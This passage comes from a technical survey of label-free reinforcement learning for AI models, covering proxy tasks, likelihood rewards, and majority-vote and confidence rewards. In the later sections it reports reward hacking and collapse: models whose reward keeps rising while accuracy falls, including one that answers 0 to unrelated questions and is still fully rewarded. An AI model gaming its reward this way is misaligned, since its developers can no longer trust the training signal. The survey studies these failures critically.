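In the fifth task, the program picks two points, and the model has to work out where the second lies from the point of view of an imagined object that is at the first and faces a given direction. For example, if the object faces the camera and the second point is to its right in the picture, the correct answer is "left". The program computes the answer by shifting and rotating the coordinates.

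On the harder tasks, the untrained model gave a validly formatted answer less than 5% of the time, and reinforcement learning alone was unstable. Liu and colleagues therefore began with supervised fine-tuning on about 3,600 examples, then ran 360 steps of GRPO with five answers per question. They gave no partial credit. The lack of partial credit is less of a problem with three regions than with nine tiles, because five random guesses at the order of three regions include the right one about 60% of the time.

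| Model | Untrained | Trained | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 45.91 | 50.54 | 4.63 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.69 | 56.58 | 3.89 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 60.14 | 61.43 | 1.29 |

These are averages over seven spatial benchmarks. The trained models reasoned before answering, while the untrained ones answered directly, which gave the two older models higher average scores. With reasoning, the untrained 7B model scored 49.58, so the gain would have been much larger, at 7 points, if both versions had reasoned. The comparison covers both training stages, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

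Training the 7B model only on depth ordering raised its score on questions about object height from 52.6 to 63.5, but lowered its maze score from 35.1 to 28.7. Training only on flipped tiles raised the maze score to 43.6. Training on all five tasks gave 58.9 on height and 42.5 on mazes. As in the video experiments, mixing tasks avoided the drop but kept only part of the largest gain.

### Sound and robot recordings

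Audio recordings have a time order too. In *Audio-R1*, Jeong, Ravanelli and colleagues (2026) built three multiple-choice tasks from about 24,000 recordings: recognising an exact copy of a clip, choosing the piece that fills a silent gap, and putting three segments in order. Reinforcement learning on all three tasks raised the scores of four audio-language models by 1.0 to 4.4 points on each of three benchmarks.

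Ordering was the hardest task for Qwen2.5-Omni, which scored 27.3% on it before training, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Training on ordering alone raised the benchmark average by 1.8 points, less than recognising copies (2.2) or filling gaps (2.6), though these differences are small relative to the variation between runs. Training on all three tasks together raised the average by 4.0 points.

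Supervised fine-tuning on the same audio questions scored higher on ordering, 71.4% compared with 59.7%, but added only 1.5 points on the benchmarks. Reinforcement learning also carried over better in the image results, but it doesn't always. When Sadhu and Cooper trained a video model on labelled collision questions, fine-tuning beat GRPO by 3.9 points on new questions of the same kind. Fine-tuning also did better on two sets of real videos, mainly because the GRPO model more often gave answers that the scorer couldn't parse.

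In robotics and control, researchers use time order to build the reward itself. *Rank-Then-Act* (2026) trains a vision-language model on expert videos to rank shuffled frames by task progress, then freezes the model and uses it to judge another system's attempts. The reward is the correlation between the predicted ranks and time, so it is high when the model ranks later frames as closer to completion. The ranking model is trained against a known answer, but the reward it later provides is an estimate.

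*Large Reward Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to recordings from 24 sources, mostly of real robots. Each recording supplies 11 frames, each labelled with its position on the timeline. This needs no manual labelling, but it treats elapsed time as progress. If a robot spends the first half of a recording failing to grasp a cup, the frame at the midpoint is still labelled 50%.

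## Prediction and reconstruction tasks for text

A shuffled jigsaw has one right order, and a few lines of code can check it. Text is harder to score because many different continuations can be good. Suppose a document explains how to sum the whole numbers from 1 to 100:

> Pairing the numbers from the two ends gives 50 pairs that each add up to 101 (1 + 100, 2 + 99, and so on), so the total is 5,050.

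Suppose a program hides everything after a document's first sentence, and a model continues with "That makes 50 pairs," which follows the argument but is worded differently from the original. An exact-match scorer would give this continuation 0, the same score as the incorrect "That makes 99 pairs." Looser scoring requires judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Researchers usually leave that to another language model, which can make mistakes.

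One way to avoid such a judge is to ask for an answer short enough to match exactly, such as a single word or the order of some steps. The other is to measure the probability the model assigns to the real text, without requiring the model to generate it.

### The next word

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, hide everything after some point in a document. The model reasons about what it can see, then predicts the next token. The reward in their method, RPT, is

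- 1, if the prediction exactly matches the start of the hidden text and ends where one of its tokens ends;
- 0, otherwise.

In one of the paper's examples, the visible text is "Electric force grows with charge" and the hidden text begins "size and decreases". If "size" and "and" are separate tokens, the predictions "size" and "size and" both get a reward of 1. The prediction "siz" gets 0 because it stops partway through a token, and "magnitude" gets 0 even though it fits the sentence.

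This check is exact, so RPT is RLVR in the strict sense. But the check verifies only that the model predicted the author's wording, which it might do by understanding the passage or by recalling it from training.

Many tokens are too easy to predict to give GRPO a signal, so Dong and colleagues used a small model to find positions where the next token was uncertain. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which had already been trained on R1's outputs to reason, on text from 4,428 competition mathematics problems and their solutions. Training ran for 1,000 steps with 256 questions per step and eight answers per question, so the model generated about two million chains of reasoning.

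They tested next-token accuracy on held-out text at three levels of difficulty:

| Model and method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, predicting directly | 41.60% | 29.46% | 20.43% |
| Untrained, reasoning first | 3.31% | 1.66% | 1.41% |
| Trained, reasoning first | 45.11% | 33.56% | 23.75% |

Most of the rise from 3% to 45% restored accuracy the model already had when it predicted directly, without reasoning. The gain over direct prediction was 3 to 4 points. The low starting score also depended on the prompt. In a separate test, rewording it raised the untrained model's accuracy from 3.0% to 6.0%.

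Scores on the target tasks rose after training from 36.1 to 39.0 on SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) and from 68.9 to 71.1 on MMLU-Pro (questions from many subjects), with the model reasoning in both the before and after tests. Dong and colleagues also report beating a 32-billion-parameter model by 7 and about 22 points, but the scores they list give leads of only 1.8 and 14.6 points, and the larger model answered without reasoning.

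#### Rewarding useful reasoning

RPT gives no signal when all eight predictions are wrong. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, avoid this by rewarding reasoning that makes the real next token more likely:

reward = log p(next token | context, reasoning) − log q(next token | context)

Here p is the probability from the model after it has reasoned, and q is the probability from a slowly updated copy that doesn't reason. Suppose the copy gives "size" a 10% chance. The model samples three chains of reasoning, which change the chance to 40%, 10% and 5%. Their rewards are

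- ln(0.40 ÷ 0.10) = 1.39
- ln(0.10 ÷ 0.10) = 0
- ln(0.05 ÷ 0.10) = −0.69

RLP subtracts the group's average reward from each chain's reward and multiplies the difference by G ÷ (G − 1), where G is the number of chains. It doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The three advantages are 1.73, −0.35 and −1.39. The first chain gets a positive advantage even if the model still ranks "magnitude" as the most likely next word.

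The check is probabilistic. The document supplies the token, and a program can compute the reward exactly, but the reward measures the model's own probabilities, so it doesn't grade answers as simply right or wrong. Hatamizadeh and colleagues call the method "verifier-free". Unlike a reward for confidence alone, this reward depends on text that the model didn't write.

They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on a billion tokens of ordinary pre-training text, using one randomly chosen target token per document. For comparison, they gave another copy ordinary next-token training on the same text. All versions then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and RLVR:

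| Training | Average before post-training | Average after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9 | 41.6 |
| Ordinary next-token training | 32.9 | 42.2 |
| RLP | 38.1 | 44.9 |

The printed averages are lower than those in the table because the sum of five mathematics scores is divided by six. Correcting this hardly changes the differences. Hatamizadeh and colleagues say that the gains compound with post-training, but RLP's lead over ordinary training falls from 5.2 points before post-training to 2.7 after it.

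Performance depended heavily on how long the reasoning could be. On a slightly different set of benchmarks, the average was 11.50 with a limit of 64 tokens, compared with 34.19 for the untrained model. The average rose to 42.17 with a limit of 2,048 tokens, and doubling that limit added almost nothing.

#### Longer hidden passages

The same reward can cover a longer hidden passage by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens, but then one surprising token can outweigh the rest. Suppose a model writes a forecast that adds 0.1 to the log-probability of each of 49 hidden tokens but cuts the probability of the remaining token from 50% to 0.05%. The total change is 4.9 − 6.9 = −2.0, so the forecast gets a negative score even though it improved the prediction of 49 of the 50 tokens.

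*Likelihood scoring for continuations of mathematical text* (2026) reports that a few such tokens often dominate the raw score, and limits each one's contribution. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes a version that divides the log-probability by the length of the reference text. This keeps length alone from giving long passages larger totals, but the forecast above would still have a negative score.

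### The next sentence or a missing one

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, ask for a whole sentence. In their method, RLPT, the model sometimes sees only the text before the hidden sentence and sometimes also sees the sentence after it. The second version resembles the fill-the-gap tasks for images. Training maximises

average reward for next sentences + λ × average reward for missing sentences

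where λ is a weight between 0 and 1.

The scorer in RLPT is a language model that compares the prediction with the real text and returns 1 if they mean the same thing and 0 if they don't. The real text is known, but the scorer only estimates whether the prediction matches it, so the reward is "verifiable" only in a loose sense. Li and colleagues report no test of the scores against human judgments.

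Li and colleagues first required the prediction to match exactly one sentence in meaning. This rejected many good answers because sentences carry very different amounts of information. In the summing example, a model might continue with "That makes 50 pairs, for a total of 5,050." This covers two sentences of the original, so it scores 0 under this rule. The researchers then showed the scorer several sentences and asked whether the prediction matched the beginning of that passage. Under the new rule, the answer scores 1, and "That makes 99 pairs" still scores 0. The change made training more stable and improved results on mathematics.

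The training text came from sources such as Wikipedia, scientific papers and online discussions, plus selected mathematics questions with answers. Before RLPT, each model had supervised fine-tuning so that it could follow the instructions. These are the averages over six general benchmarks:

| Model | After fine-tuning | After RLPT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.0 | 33.1 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.6 | 54.8 | 4.2 |
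| Qwen3-8B | 57.1 | 59.1 | 2.0 |

Nearly two-thirds of the Llama model's gain came from GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions. The model's score on it rose from 16.7 to 28.3, but random guessing would score about 25, so much of that gain may come from learning to answer in the expected format.

Results on mathematics are stronger. Across five benchmarks, Qwen3-4B averaged 46.0 after fine-tuning, 51.8 after RLPT, 52.5 after RLVR on mathematics problems, and 54.3 after RLPT followed by RLVR. RLPT alone thus came close to RLVR alone, although the mathematics questions in its training text may have helped.

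### Steps in a solution

A written solution has an order, so a program can shuffle its steps much as it would shuffle video clips. Wang, Gao and Ke (2025), in *Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards*, combine this with hiding formulas, theorem names and reasoning steps. Their method, MR-RLVR, uses one of two rewards for each question:

ordering reward = steps in the correct position ÷ number of steps

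filling reward = sum of match scores ÷ number of gaps scored

In a six-step proof, an answer that swaps two steps earns 4/6 ≈ 0.67. This scoring rule, like the one from Wu and colleagues, ignores relative order, so an answer that only moves the first step to the end earns 0.

The ordering check is exact, but the recorded order isn't always the only valid one. If a proof establishes two independent facts and then combines them, either fact can come first.

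The scorer checks each gap with MathRuler, a program that compares mathematical expressions, and uses text similarity where necessary. If three gaps score 1, 1 and 0.4, the filling reward is their average, 2.4/3 = 0.8. This reward is exact when MathRuler can establish that two expressions match, and approximate when the scorer has to compare wording.

Other models also did much of the work of producing the questions. DeepSeek models had written the solutions to the calculation problems, OpenAI's o3-mini tidied them, and DeepSeek-R1 chose the gaps and divided the solutions into steps. The model being trained therefore reconstructs text written partly by other models.

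Wang and colleagues trained two small models on 20,000 of these questions, then on 5,000 calculation problems with checkable final answers. The comparison models had only the ordinary GRPO training on final answers. The table gives the accuracy of a single attempt:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO | Qwen2.5-3B, MR-RLVR | R1-Distill-1.5B, GRPO | R1-Distill-1.5B, MR-RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 5.63 | 6.30 | 18.70 | 19.43 |
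| AIME 2025 | 2.03 | 2.76 | 15.94 | 17.24 |
| AMC 2023 | 36.13 | 40.82 | 62.30 | 63.01 |
| MATH500 | 63.30 | 65.87 | 78.05 | 78.51 |

The average gain was 2.2 points for the first model and 0.8 for the second. Wang and colleagues report an average relative gain of 9.86%, which sounds much larger because benchmarks with very low scores weigh heavily in it. On AIME 2025, for example, the first model's gain of 0.73 points is a relative gain of 36%. MR-RLVR usually still did better when the models had several attempts at each problem, but on AIME 2024 the first model's chance of solving a problem in eight attempts fell from 17.29% to 15.43%.

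As with images, multiple choice makes it easy to check whether a model has filled a gap correctly. In *Golden Goose* (2026), a language model hides important reasoning steps in internet text and writes plausible wrong answers to offer alongside the original steps. This produced over 700,000 questions from sources such as science textbooks, and training on them improved models that had stopped improving on existing RLVR data. The check is exact, but a question is unfair if an option marked wrong is also a valid step. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) uses multiple choice for tasks with no standard answer.

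### Turning open-ended writing into a guessing game

A summary or a story has no hidden original to recover, so Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From RLVR to RLSVR*, use what they call reinforcement learning with self-verifiable rewards (RLSVR). A program makes a secret choice that affects how models do the target task. The models then have to work out the choice from the results, and the program can check their guesses.

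SpyRL works like a party game. Five players, all using the same model, each summarize a government report. Before they write, the program picks one player as the spy and removes a continuous 20% of the report from the spy's copy. All five then read the summaries and vote for the one they think the spy wrote. A voter gets 1 for identifying the spy and 0 otherwise.

Writers do better when they attract fewer votes:

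spy's reward = −β × (s − c)

other writer's reward = β × (s − c) ÷ 4 − λ × (v − c)

Here s is the number of votes for the spy, c is the average number for the other four writers, and v is the number for the writer in question. The weights β and λ are positive. Suppose the spy gets three votes and two other writers get one each. Then c = 0.5, and with both weights set to 1 the rewards are:

| Writer | Votes | Reward |
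|---|---|---|
| Spy | 3 | −2.500 |
| Two suspected writers | 1 each | 0.125 each |
| Two unsuspected writers | 0 | 1.125 each |

The rewards add up to zero. Because the spy's task is harder, training compares each writer's reward with the typical reward for that role. Training with this correction raised Qwen3-4B's average on seven reasoning benchmarks from 41.4 to 50.4, while training without it lowered the average to 37.5.

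Only the voters' reward comes from an exact check. Writing is the target task, but the writers' reward comes from model votes, and a comment in the published algorithm labels it "non-verifiable". Training only the voters raised accuracy on MATH500 from 68.2% to 69.2%, training only the writers raised it to 72.3%, and alternating between the two raised it to 79.5%. The exact check is therefore useful mainly because it keeps improving the voters.

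The votes seem to track quality. In 100 games each of summarising and story writing, players with more votes tended to get worse rankings from GPT-4o. Ten PhD students also ranked stories without knowing which model wrote them, and placed the trained Qwen3-4B's stories above the untrained model's 80% of the time on one set of prompts and 85% on another.

Wang and colleagues also compared SpyRL with training in which an outside model graded stories against a list of criteria. With GPT-4o judging the results, SpyRL won 59% and 56% of the time against training graded by Qwen3.5-27B, and 49% and 48% of the time against training graded by GPT-4o. The second pair of figures may understate SpyRL's performance, because GPT-4o was both the grader during training and the final judge. Grading cost about $200 with Qwen and $900 with GPT-4o.

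SpyRL's gains on mathematics are harder to interpret. It raised Qwen3-4B's MATH500 score from 68.2% to 79.5%, but Li and colleagues got 83.6% from a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B before any proxy training. Training on one task also didn't always help with others. Training on summaries improved stories and vice versa, but GPT-4o picked the mathematics-trained model's stories over the untrained model's only 41% of the time.

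### Rewards taken from instructions

Some instructions state requirements that a program can check by counting, such as a request for a poem with fewer than 13 sentences and no commas. Ren, He and colleagues (2025) call these hard constraints in *Instructions are all you need*. A request for a humorous tone is a soft constraint, which a program can't check this way.

For soft constraints, they train a classifier without human labels. If an instruction asks for a funny poem, for example, the model writes one poem from the full instruction and another from the instruction with the request for humor removed. They label the first as meeting the constraint and the second as failing it. These labels may be wrong, since the model may write an unfunny poem when asked for humor or a funny one when not asked.

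The reward is the average over all constraints. Suppose the poem has 10 sentences and one comma, and the classifier gives it an 80% chance of being humorous. The reward is

(1 + 0 + 0.8) ÷ 3 = 0.6

The two hard checks are exact, while the soft one is a model's estimate. Hard constraints also aren't proxy tasks in the usual sense, because following the instruction is the skill people want. The program checks the target task directly, as in the instruction-following part of *Tülu 3*.

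In 50 groups of responses, human annotators largely agreed with the order implied by the automatic labels. The classifier trained on those labels was less reliable. On a separate set of responses to instructions with four constraints, its rank correlation with human rankings was 0.63, compared with 0.78 for QwQ-32B, a much larger model used as a judge. But the classifier was over 100 times faster, and training with it gave nearly the same score on IFEval, a benchmark of checkable constraints (71.7 compared with 72.5).

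Training raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's IFEval score from 73.9 to 78.9. Gains on five benchmarks with different kinds of constraint were smaller, between 0.1 and 2.6 points. For a 7B model distilled from R1, IFEval rose from 61.7 to 71.7, and removing the program's checks reduced that gain by 4.2 points.

Only part of the training was free of labels and outside supervision, although Ren and colleagues describe the training that way. GPT-4o wrote the constraints, and the training data included 6,430 mathematics and science questions, for which the reward depended on a correct answer.

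### How far "verifiable" applies

An exact check can still depend on a model that helped make the question. The table separates the two:

| Method | Type of check | What other models contributed |
|---|---|---|
| RPT | Exact | Choosing difficult tokens |
| RLP | Probabilistic | Nothing at the scoring stage beyond a slower copy of the same model |
| RLPT | Done by a model | The scorer's verdict and some filtering of the text |
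| MR-RLVR, ordering | Exact | Some of the solutions and the division into steps |
| MR-RLVR, filling | Partly exact, partly text similarity | Some of the solutions and the choice of gaps |
| *Golden Goose* | Exact | The choice of gaps and the wrong options |
| SpyRL, voters | Exact | Nothing |
| SpyRL, writers | Done by a model | The other players' votes |
| Instructions, hard constraints | Exact | The constraints |
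| Instructions, soft constraints | Done by a model | The constraints and the classifier's estimate |

RPT is the closest to an image puzzle because the document contains the answer and code can compare the prediction with it directly. It also accepts the narrowest range of answers. The methods that accept different wording or judge a whole summary need a model as part of the reward computation.

### Comparison with ordinary training

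Ordinary next-token training uses much less compute per token of text than reinforcement learning. In the main RLP set-up, the model generates 16 chains of reasoning, each up to 2,048 tokens long, to learn from a single token of the document. A fair test therefore has to give ordinary training the same compute, which means training on far more text.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues ran this test with Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The average excludes AIME 2025, so it isn't comparable with the earlier RLP table:

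| Training | Text | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 34.19 |
| Ordinary, same text | 170 million tokens | 35.01 |
| Ordinary, same compute | 6 billion tokens | 38.04 |
| RLP | 170 million tokens | 43.36 |

At equal compute, RLP still led by 5.3 points. This is the best evidence that reinforcement learning on text can beat ordinary training, but it comes from one small model and one dataset, Nemotron-CrossThink, which mixes mathematics and general reasoning material prepared for fine-tuning. RLP also did well on ordinary web pages, with an average of 42.13, but the researchers did not run an equal-compute comparison for those. They also did not report how much of the 5.3-point lead remained after post-training, which had halved RLP's lead in their other experiment.

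Hatamizadeh and colleagues applied RLP to 250 million tokens, starting from a late checkpoint of the 12-billion-parameter Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2. The comparison model instead had another 200 billion tokens of ordinary training. The RLP model led by 18.5 points before post-training, 61.32 to 42.81, but by only 2.8 points afterwards. Fine-tuning and RLVR could therefore supply most of RLP's initial advantage anyway, perhaps including the habit of giving answers in the expected form.

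They also compared RLP with RPT at equal compute, and RLP scored about 7 points higher. However, they used a base model for both methods, while Dong and colleagues designed their RPT experiments around a model that could already reason.

On 200 reasoning questions, Dong and colleagues' starting model scored 51.2, RPT raised this to 56.3, and ordinary training on the same text lowered it to 10.7. The two training methods didn't use equal compute, and the drop may have happened because the short written solutions taught a reasoning model to stop reasoning at length. The comparison with the starting model is therefore more informative, and it shows a gain of 5.1 points, or about ten questions.

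The other methods have not been compared with ordinary training using equal compute. Li and colleagues compare RLPT with the model after fine-tuning, but not with a copy given ordinary training on the same text. MR-RLVR adds a training stage that its comparison models don't get. SpyRL is compared mainly with other methods in which models train on their own questions.

Ren and colleagues include supervised fine-tuning but don't say whether it used the same compute. It raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's IFEval score by only 0.6 points and lowered the model's scores on two other benchmarks. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) reports that rewards based on reference texts beat fine-tuning on ten times as much data in open-ended tasks. That is a much stronger comparison than one on equal data, though the amount of data doesn't determine the amount of compute.

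The best balance may also change with the compute budget. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) models how to divide compute between ordinary pre-training and standard reinforcement learning. For a fixed model size, pre-training contributes most to the final score when the total budget is small, and the best share for reinforcement learning increases as the budget grows. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) studies when to start reinforcement learning by applying its standard form to early checkpoints, without changing the next-token objective. Neither paper tests the text proxies described here, but if the same pattern holds for them, RLP's lead could change with the budget.

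## Rewards from a model's own answers

A proxy task avoids expert labels by changing the question. A developer can instead keep the target question, such as a math problem with no answer key, and compute the reward from the model's own answers. Most of these methods reward either agreement among the answers or the model's confidence in them. Some papers call the rewards "self-supervised proxy rewards", but the methods don't use proxy tasks, because the data contains no known answer to check against.

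### Agreement and confidence

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, reward agreement. The model answers a question many times, and the most common answer, a*, serves as the label. The reward for answer aᵢ is

rᵢ = 1 if aᵢ = a*, and 0 otherwise

This is usually called a majority-vote reward, although a* needs only more votes than any other answer, not more than half. TTRL stands for test-time reinforcement learning, so named because the model trains on the test questions without being given the correct answers.

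Zuo and colleagues sampled 64 answers for each vote and trained on 32 of them. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA-Diamond. Models trained on one benchmark also improved on the others.

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, reward confidence. Their method, Intuitor, uses a measure called self-certainty. At each token, it compares the model's probabilities for the next token with a uniform distribution over the whole vocabulary:

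self-certainty at one token = −(1 ÷ V) × sum of ln(V × pⱼ) over all V tokens in the vocabulary

Here pⱼ is the probability of token j. The reward is the average self-certainty over all tokens in the response. With a vocabulary of only four tokens, self-certainty would be 0 if each had a probability of 25%, 0.43 if one had 70% and the others 10% each, and 2.08 if one had 97% and the others 1% each. The formula doesn't depend on which token is right, so a confident mistake can score as well as a confident correct answer.

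Both rewards worked well in an early test. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 math problems and measured its accuracy on grade-school math (GSM8K), harder math (MATH500) and programming (LiveCodeBench):

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% |
| Correct answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% |
| Majority vote | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% |
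| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% |

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, classify rewards that need no human labels by where they come from:

| Source | Group | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself (intrinsic) | Confidence | Self-certainty, low entropy, high probability |
| The model itself (intrinsic) | Agreement | Majority vote |
| Outside the model (external) | Unlabelled data | RPT, RLP, RLPT |
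| Outside the model (external) | Answers that are hard to find but easy to check | Running code against tests, checking formal proofs |

Image and video puzzles fit the unlabelled-data group, although He and colleagues' own examples there are all text methods.

### When most answers share a mistake

Suppose a model answers the question about the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 sixteen times. Ten answers are 4,950, which is the sum up to 99, and six are 5,050. The vote makes 4,950 the label, and GRPO computes these advantages:

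| Answer | Votes | Advantage with majority vote | Advantage with the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,950 (wrong) | 10 | 0.77 | −0.77 |
| 5,050 (right) | 6 | −1.29 | 1.29 |

Rewarding the majority answer, 4,950, reverses the sign of every advantage. Training then makes 4,950 more likely, so it will probably win the next vote by a wider margin. Once all 16 answers are 4,950, every advantage is 0, and the reward can no longer move the model back toward the correct answer, 5,050.

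If the ten wrong answers had all been different, 5,050 would have won with six votes. So the main danger is systematic mistakes, which *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as a particular problem in complex reasoning.

In *Co-RL*, Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026) prove that, with one right and one wrong answer, a model that starts out right less than half the time moves toward always being wrong, and one that starts above half moves toward always being right. The right answer can win a vote by luck even when the model starts below half, but this doesn't change the direction on average. If a model is right 37.5% of the time, the right answer would win a vote among 15 samples only about 16% of the time.

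*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the same loop, in which a false but popular answer gains votes from round to round, and uses checks by an outside tool to correct the vote. *CoRE* (Mehrish, 2026) keeps the model's own answers but also considers how similar their reasoning is and how confident the model was, so a correct minority can sometimes beat a larger group that shares a wrong answer. CoRE's average gain across seven models was 21.7 points, compared with 20.4 for a plain vote.

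### Sharpening the first preference

He and colleagues argue that all intrinsic rewards work by making a model's existing preferences stronger. They start from the usual objective, which maximises reward minus β times a penalty for drifting from a reference model. If a share p of the model's responses gives the most common answer, the best policy under that objective raises the share to

p × e^(1/β) ÷ (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

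In the summing example, p is 0.625. With β = 1, the share of wrong answers would rise to 0.82 after one full round of training, 0.92 after two and 0.97 after three. A real update also raises the share, but by less. He and colleagues prove that the share approaches 100% if the same answer keeps winning and each update makes it more likely.

They tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 math problems with a confidence reward. The model's top answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only increased the model's confidence in its existing top answer.

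However, training on a wrong answer can still help with other questions. He and colleagues trained the model on six problems, one at a time, where the highest-reward answer was mostly wrong. Its answers to two unrelated problems changed from wrong to right. In another run, training on 32 problems chosen because almost every vote was wrong still improved scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. A better benchmark score doesn't show that the votes were correct, since sharpening on one question can strengthen habits that help with another.

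### Improvement, then collapse

In a longer run, He and colleagues trained the same model on about 17,000 math problems. At first, training with majority vote matched or beat training with correct answers. Later, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Adjusting the sampling temperature, batch size, drift penalty and number of answers changed when the decline began but almost never prevented it. Even with the most stable settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

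Different intrinsic rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short answers, because each added token lowers the joint probability. Ten tokens with a probability of 90% each have a joint probability of 35%, while 100 have 0.003%. Rewarding low average entropy led to repetition, because a model can predict repeated text with confidence. Majority vote and self-certainty declined most slowly.

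*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a much worse outcome for self-certainty. The study covers general Qwen2.5 models, mathematics-specialised Qwen2.5-Math models and instruction-tuned Llama 3 models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and uses questions from mathematics, science and algorithmic puzzles about graphs. The tests of majority vote and self-certainty used 1,024 training questions, with 64 per update. The planned length was 496 updates, or 31 passes through the questions, but some runs must have continued longer because the paper includes an example from step 846.

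Training with self-certainty as the reward collapsed in every setting. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, for example, collapsed on mathematics after about 200 steps. Majority vote gave lasting gains only for that same model, which improved on both mathematics and science. Rahman and colleagues conclude that majority vote works only for mathematics-specialised models, but the lasting gains come from a single small model.

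Qwen2.5-3B, trained with majority vote as the reward, improved on science questions at first, then collapsed after 500 steps. By step 846 it was answering 0 to unrelated questions. On a question about how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water to reach a certain concentration, it correctly worked out 68.4 grams in its reasoning but gave 0 as its final answer. The response still got the full reward because all the sampled answers agreed.

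The two studies probably got different results for self-certainty because their set-ups differed. Rahman and colleagues used mostly default settings and repeated a small dataset many times, whereas He and colleagues tuned each method separately and compared them over one pass through a large dataset.

Rahman and colleagues also used the correct answers to filter the training questions, which a developer without labels couldn't do. They kept only questions that the model had answered correctly between one and 15 times out of 16. This helped the rewards by removing questions the model never gets right, for which every vote produces a wrong label.

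Llama-3.2-3B did learn from majority vote after the researchers fine-tuned it on 43,500 math solutions with full reasoning. The gains were modest, but they were larger when the model also trained on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text before the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the same problems without the reasoning didn't work. Fine-tuning with the reasoning still uses labels at an earlier stage, because the researchers kept only solutions with correct final answers.

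### Small datasets and early warnings

Models can avoid collapse when they train on few problems. He et al. trained on sets of different sizes for 600 steps each. Performance stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems, but sets of 512 or more led to reward hacking. They suggest that a small set lets the model memorize individual answers without changing its general behavior much. The model trained on 512 problems drifted about twice as far from its starting point as the one trained on 32.

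This helps explain the strong early results for majority vote. Qwen2.5-Math-7B more than tripled its score on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. The reward is much safer to use when training on such a small test set than on thousands of questions.

He et al. also propose judging a model's suitability for reinforcement learning by how long it trains before collapsing. Their "Model Collapse Step" is the first step at which fewer than 1% of the majority-vote rewards match those the correct answers would give. Across seven models, those that collapsed later tended to gain more from ordinary RLVR. The test used 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for training all seven models on correct answers.

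This helps a developer choose a model, but it doesn't show when a particular run is about to fail. He and colleagues also say it needs no correct answers, but their definition compares the rewards with correct answers, so a developer without them would have to watch for other signs of failure. For example, Yang and colleagues found that rewards became less varied and responses became excessively long as training with confidence rewards continued. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) noted that the field still lacked a formal framework for when majority-vote labels are reliable.

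### Taking the label from another model

If a model keeps repeating its own mistakes, a different model may be able to correct them. Yang and colleagues train two models together and reward each for matching the other's most common answer. In the full version, called Co-RL+, the models come from different families, and one sees reworded questions. The table gives average scores over seven benchmarks in mathematics, programming and science:

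| Model | Untrained | Own majority vote | Self-certainty | Co-RL+ | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 47.3 | 45.6 | 49.3 | 47.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 38.7 | 43.1 | 39.7 | 43.9 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4 | 54.9 | 56.3 | 58.3 | 57.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7 | 46.1 | 44.8 | 47.7 | 47.1 |

Co-RL+ had the highest average for every model, even above training on correct answers. But for Qwen2.5-7B, training on correct answers gave better results on all three mathematics benchmarks. Co-RL+ had the higher average for this model because of GPQA, where it scored 31.3% and training on correct answers scored 24.2%, about what random guessing would give.

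Co-RL's advantage over training on a model's own votes was larger late in training, and at the end it was about 22 points on MATH-500. The table shows a gap of only 2 points on that benchmark for Qwen2.5-7B, so its scores presumably come from checkpoints saved before the collapse.

Training two models also takes twice the compute. To control for this, Yang and colleagues trained each model on its own votes and combined the two models' answers. The pair trained with Co-RL still scored 2.0 to 3.1 points higher.

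The second model helps only if it makes different mistakes. Yang and colleagues prove that, in the simplified case with one right and one wrong answer, two models learning at the same rate both become correct if their starting chances of being right add up to more than 100%. A model with a 37.5% chance would therefore need a partner with more than 62.5%. With a 55% partner, both would end up wrong, even though the partner would have become correct on its own, so pairing can make the better model worse on some questions.

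Other models' votes may help less when a model's own votes are already good. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used votes to choose solutions for fine-tuning. On one benchmark, a 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 4.5 points from other models' votes and 1.5 from its own. On MATH-500, a 7-billion-parameter model gained 8.5 points from other models' votes and 9.0 from its own.

#### Rewarding text that another model expects

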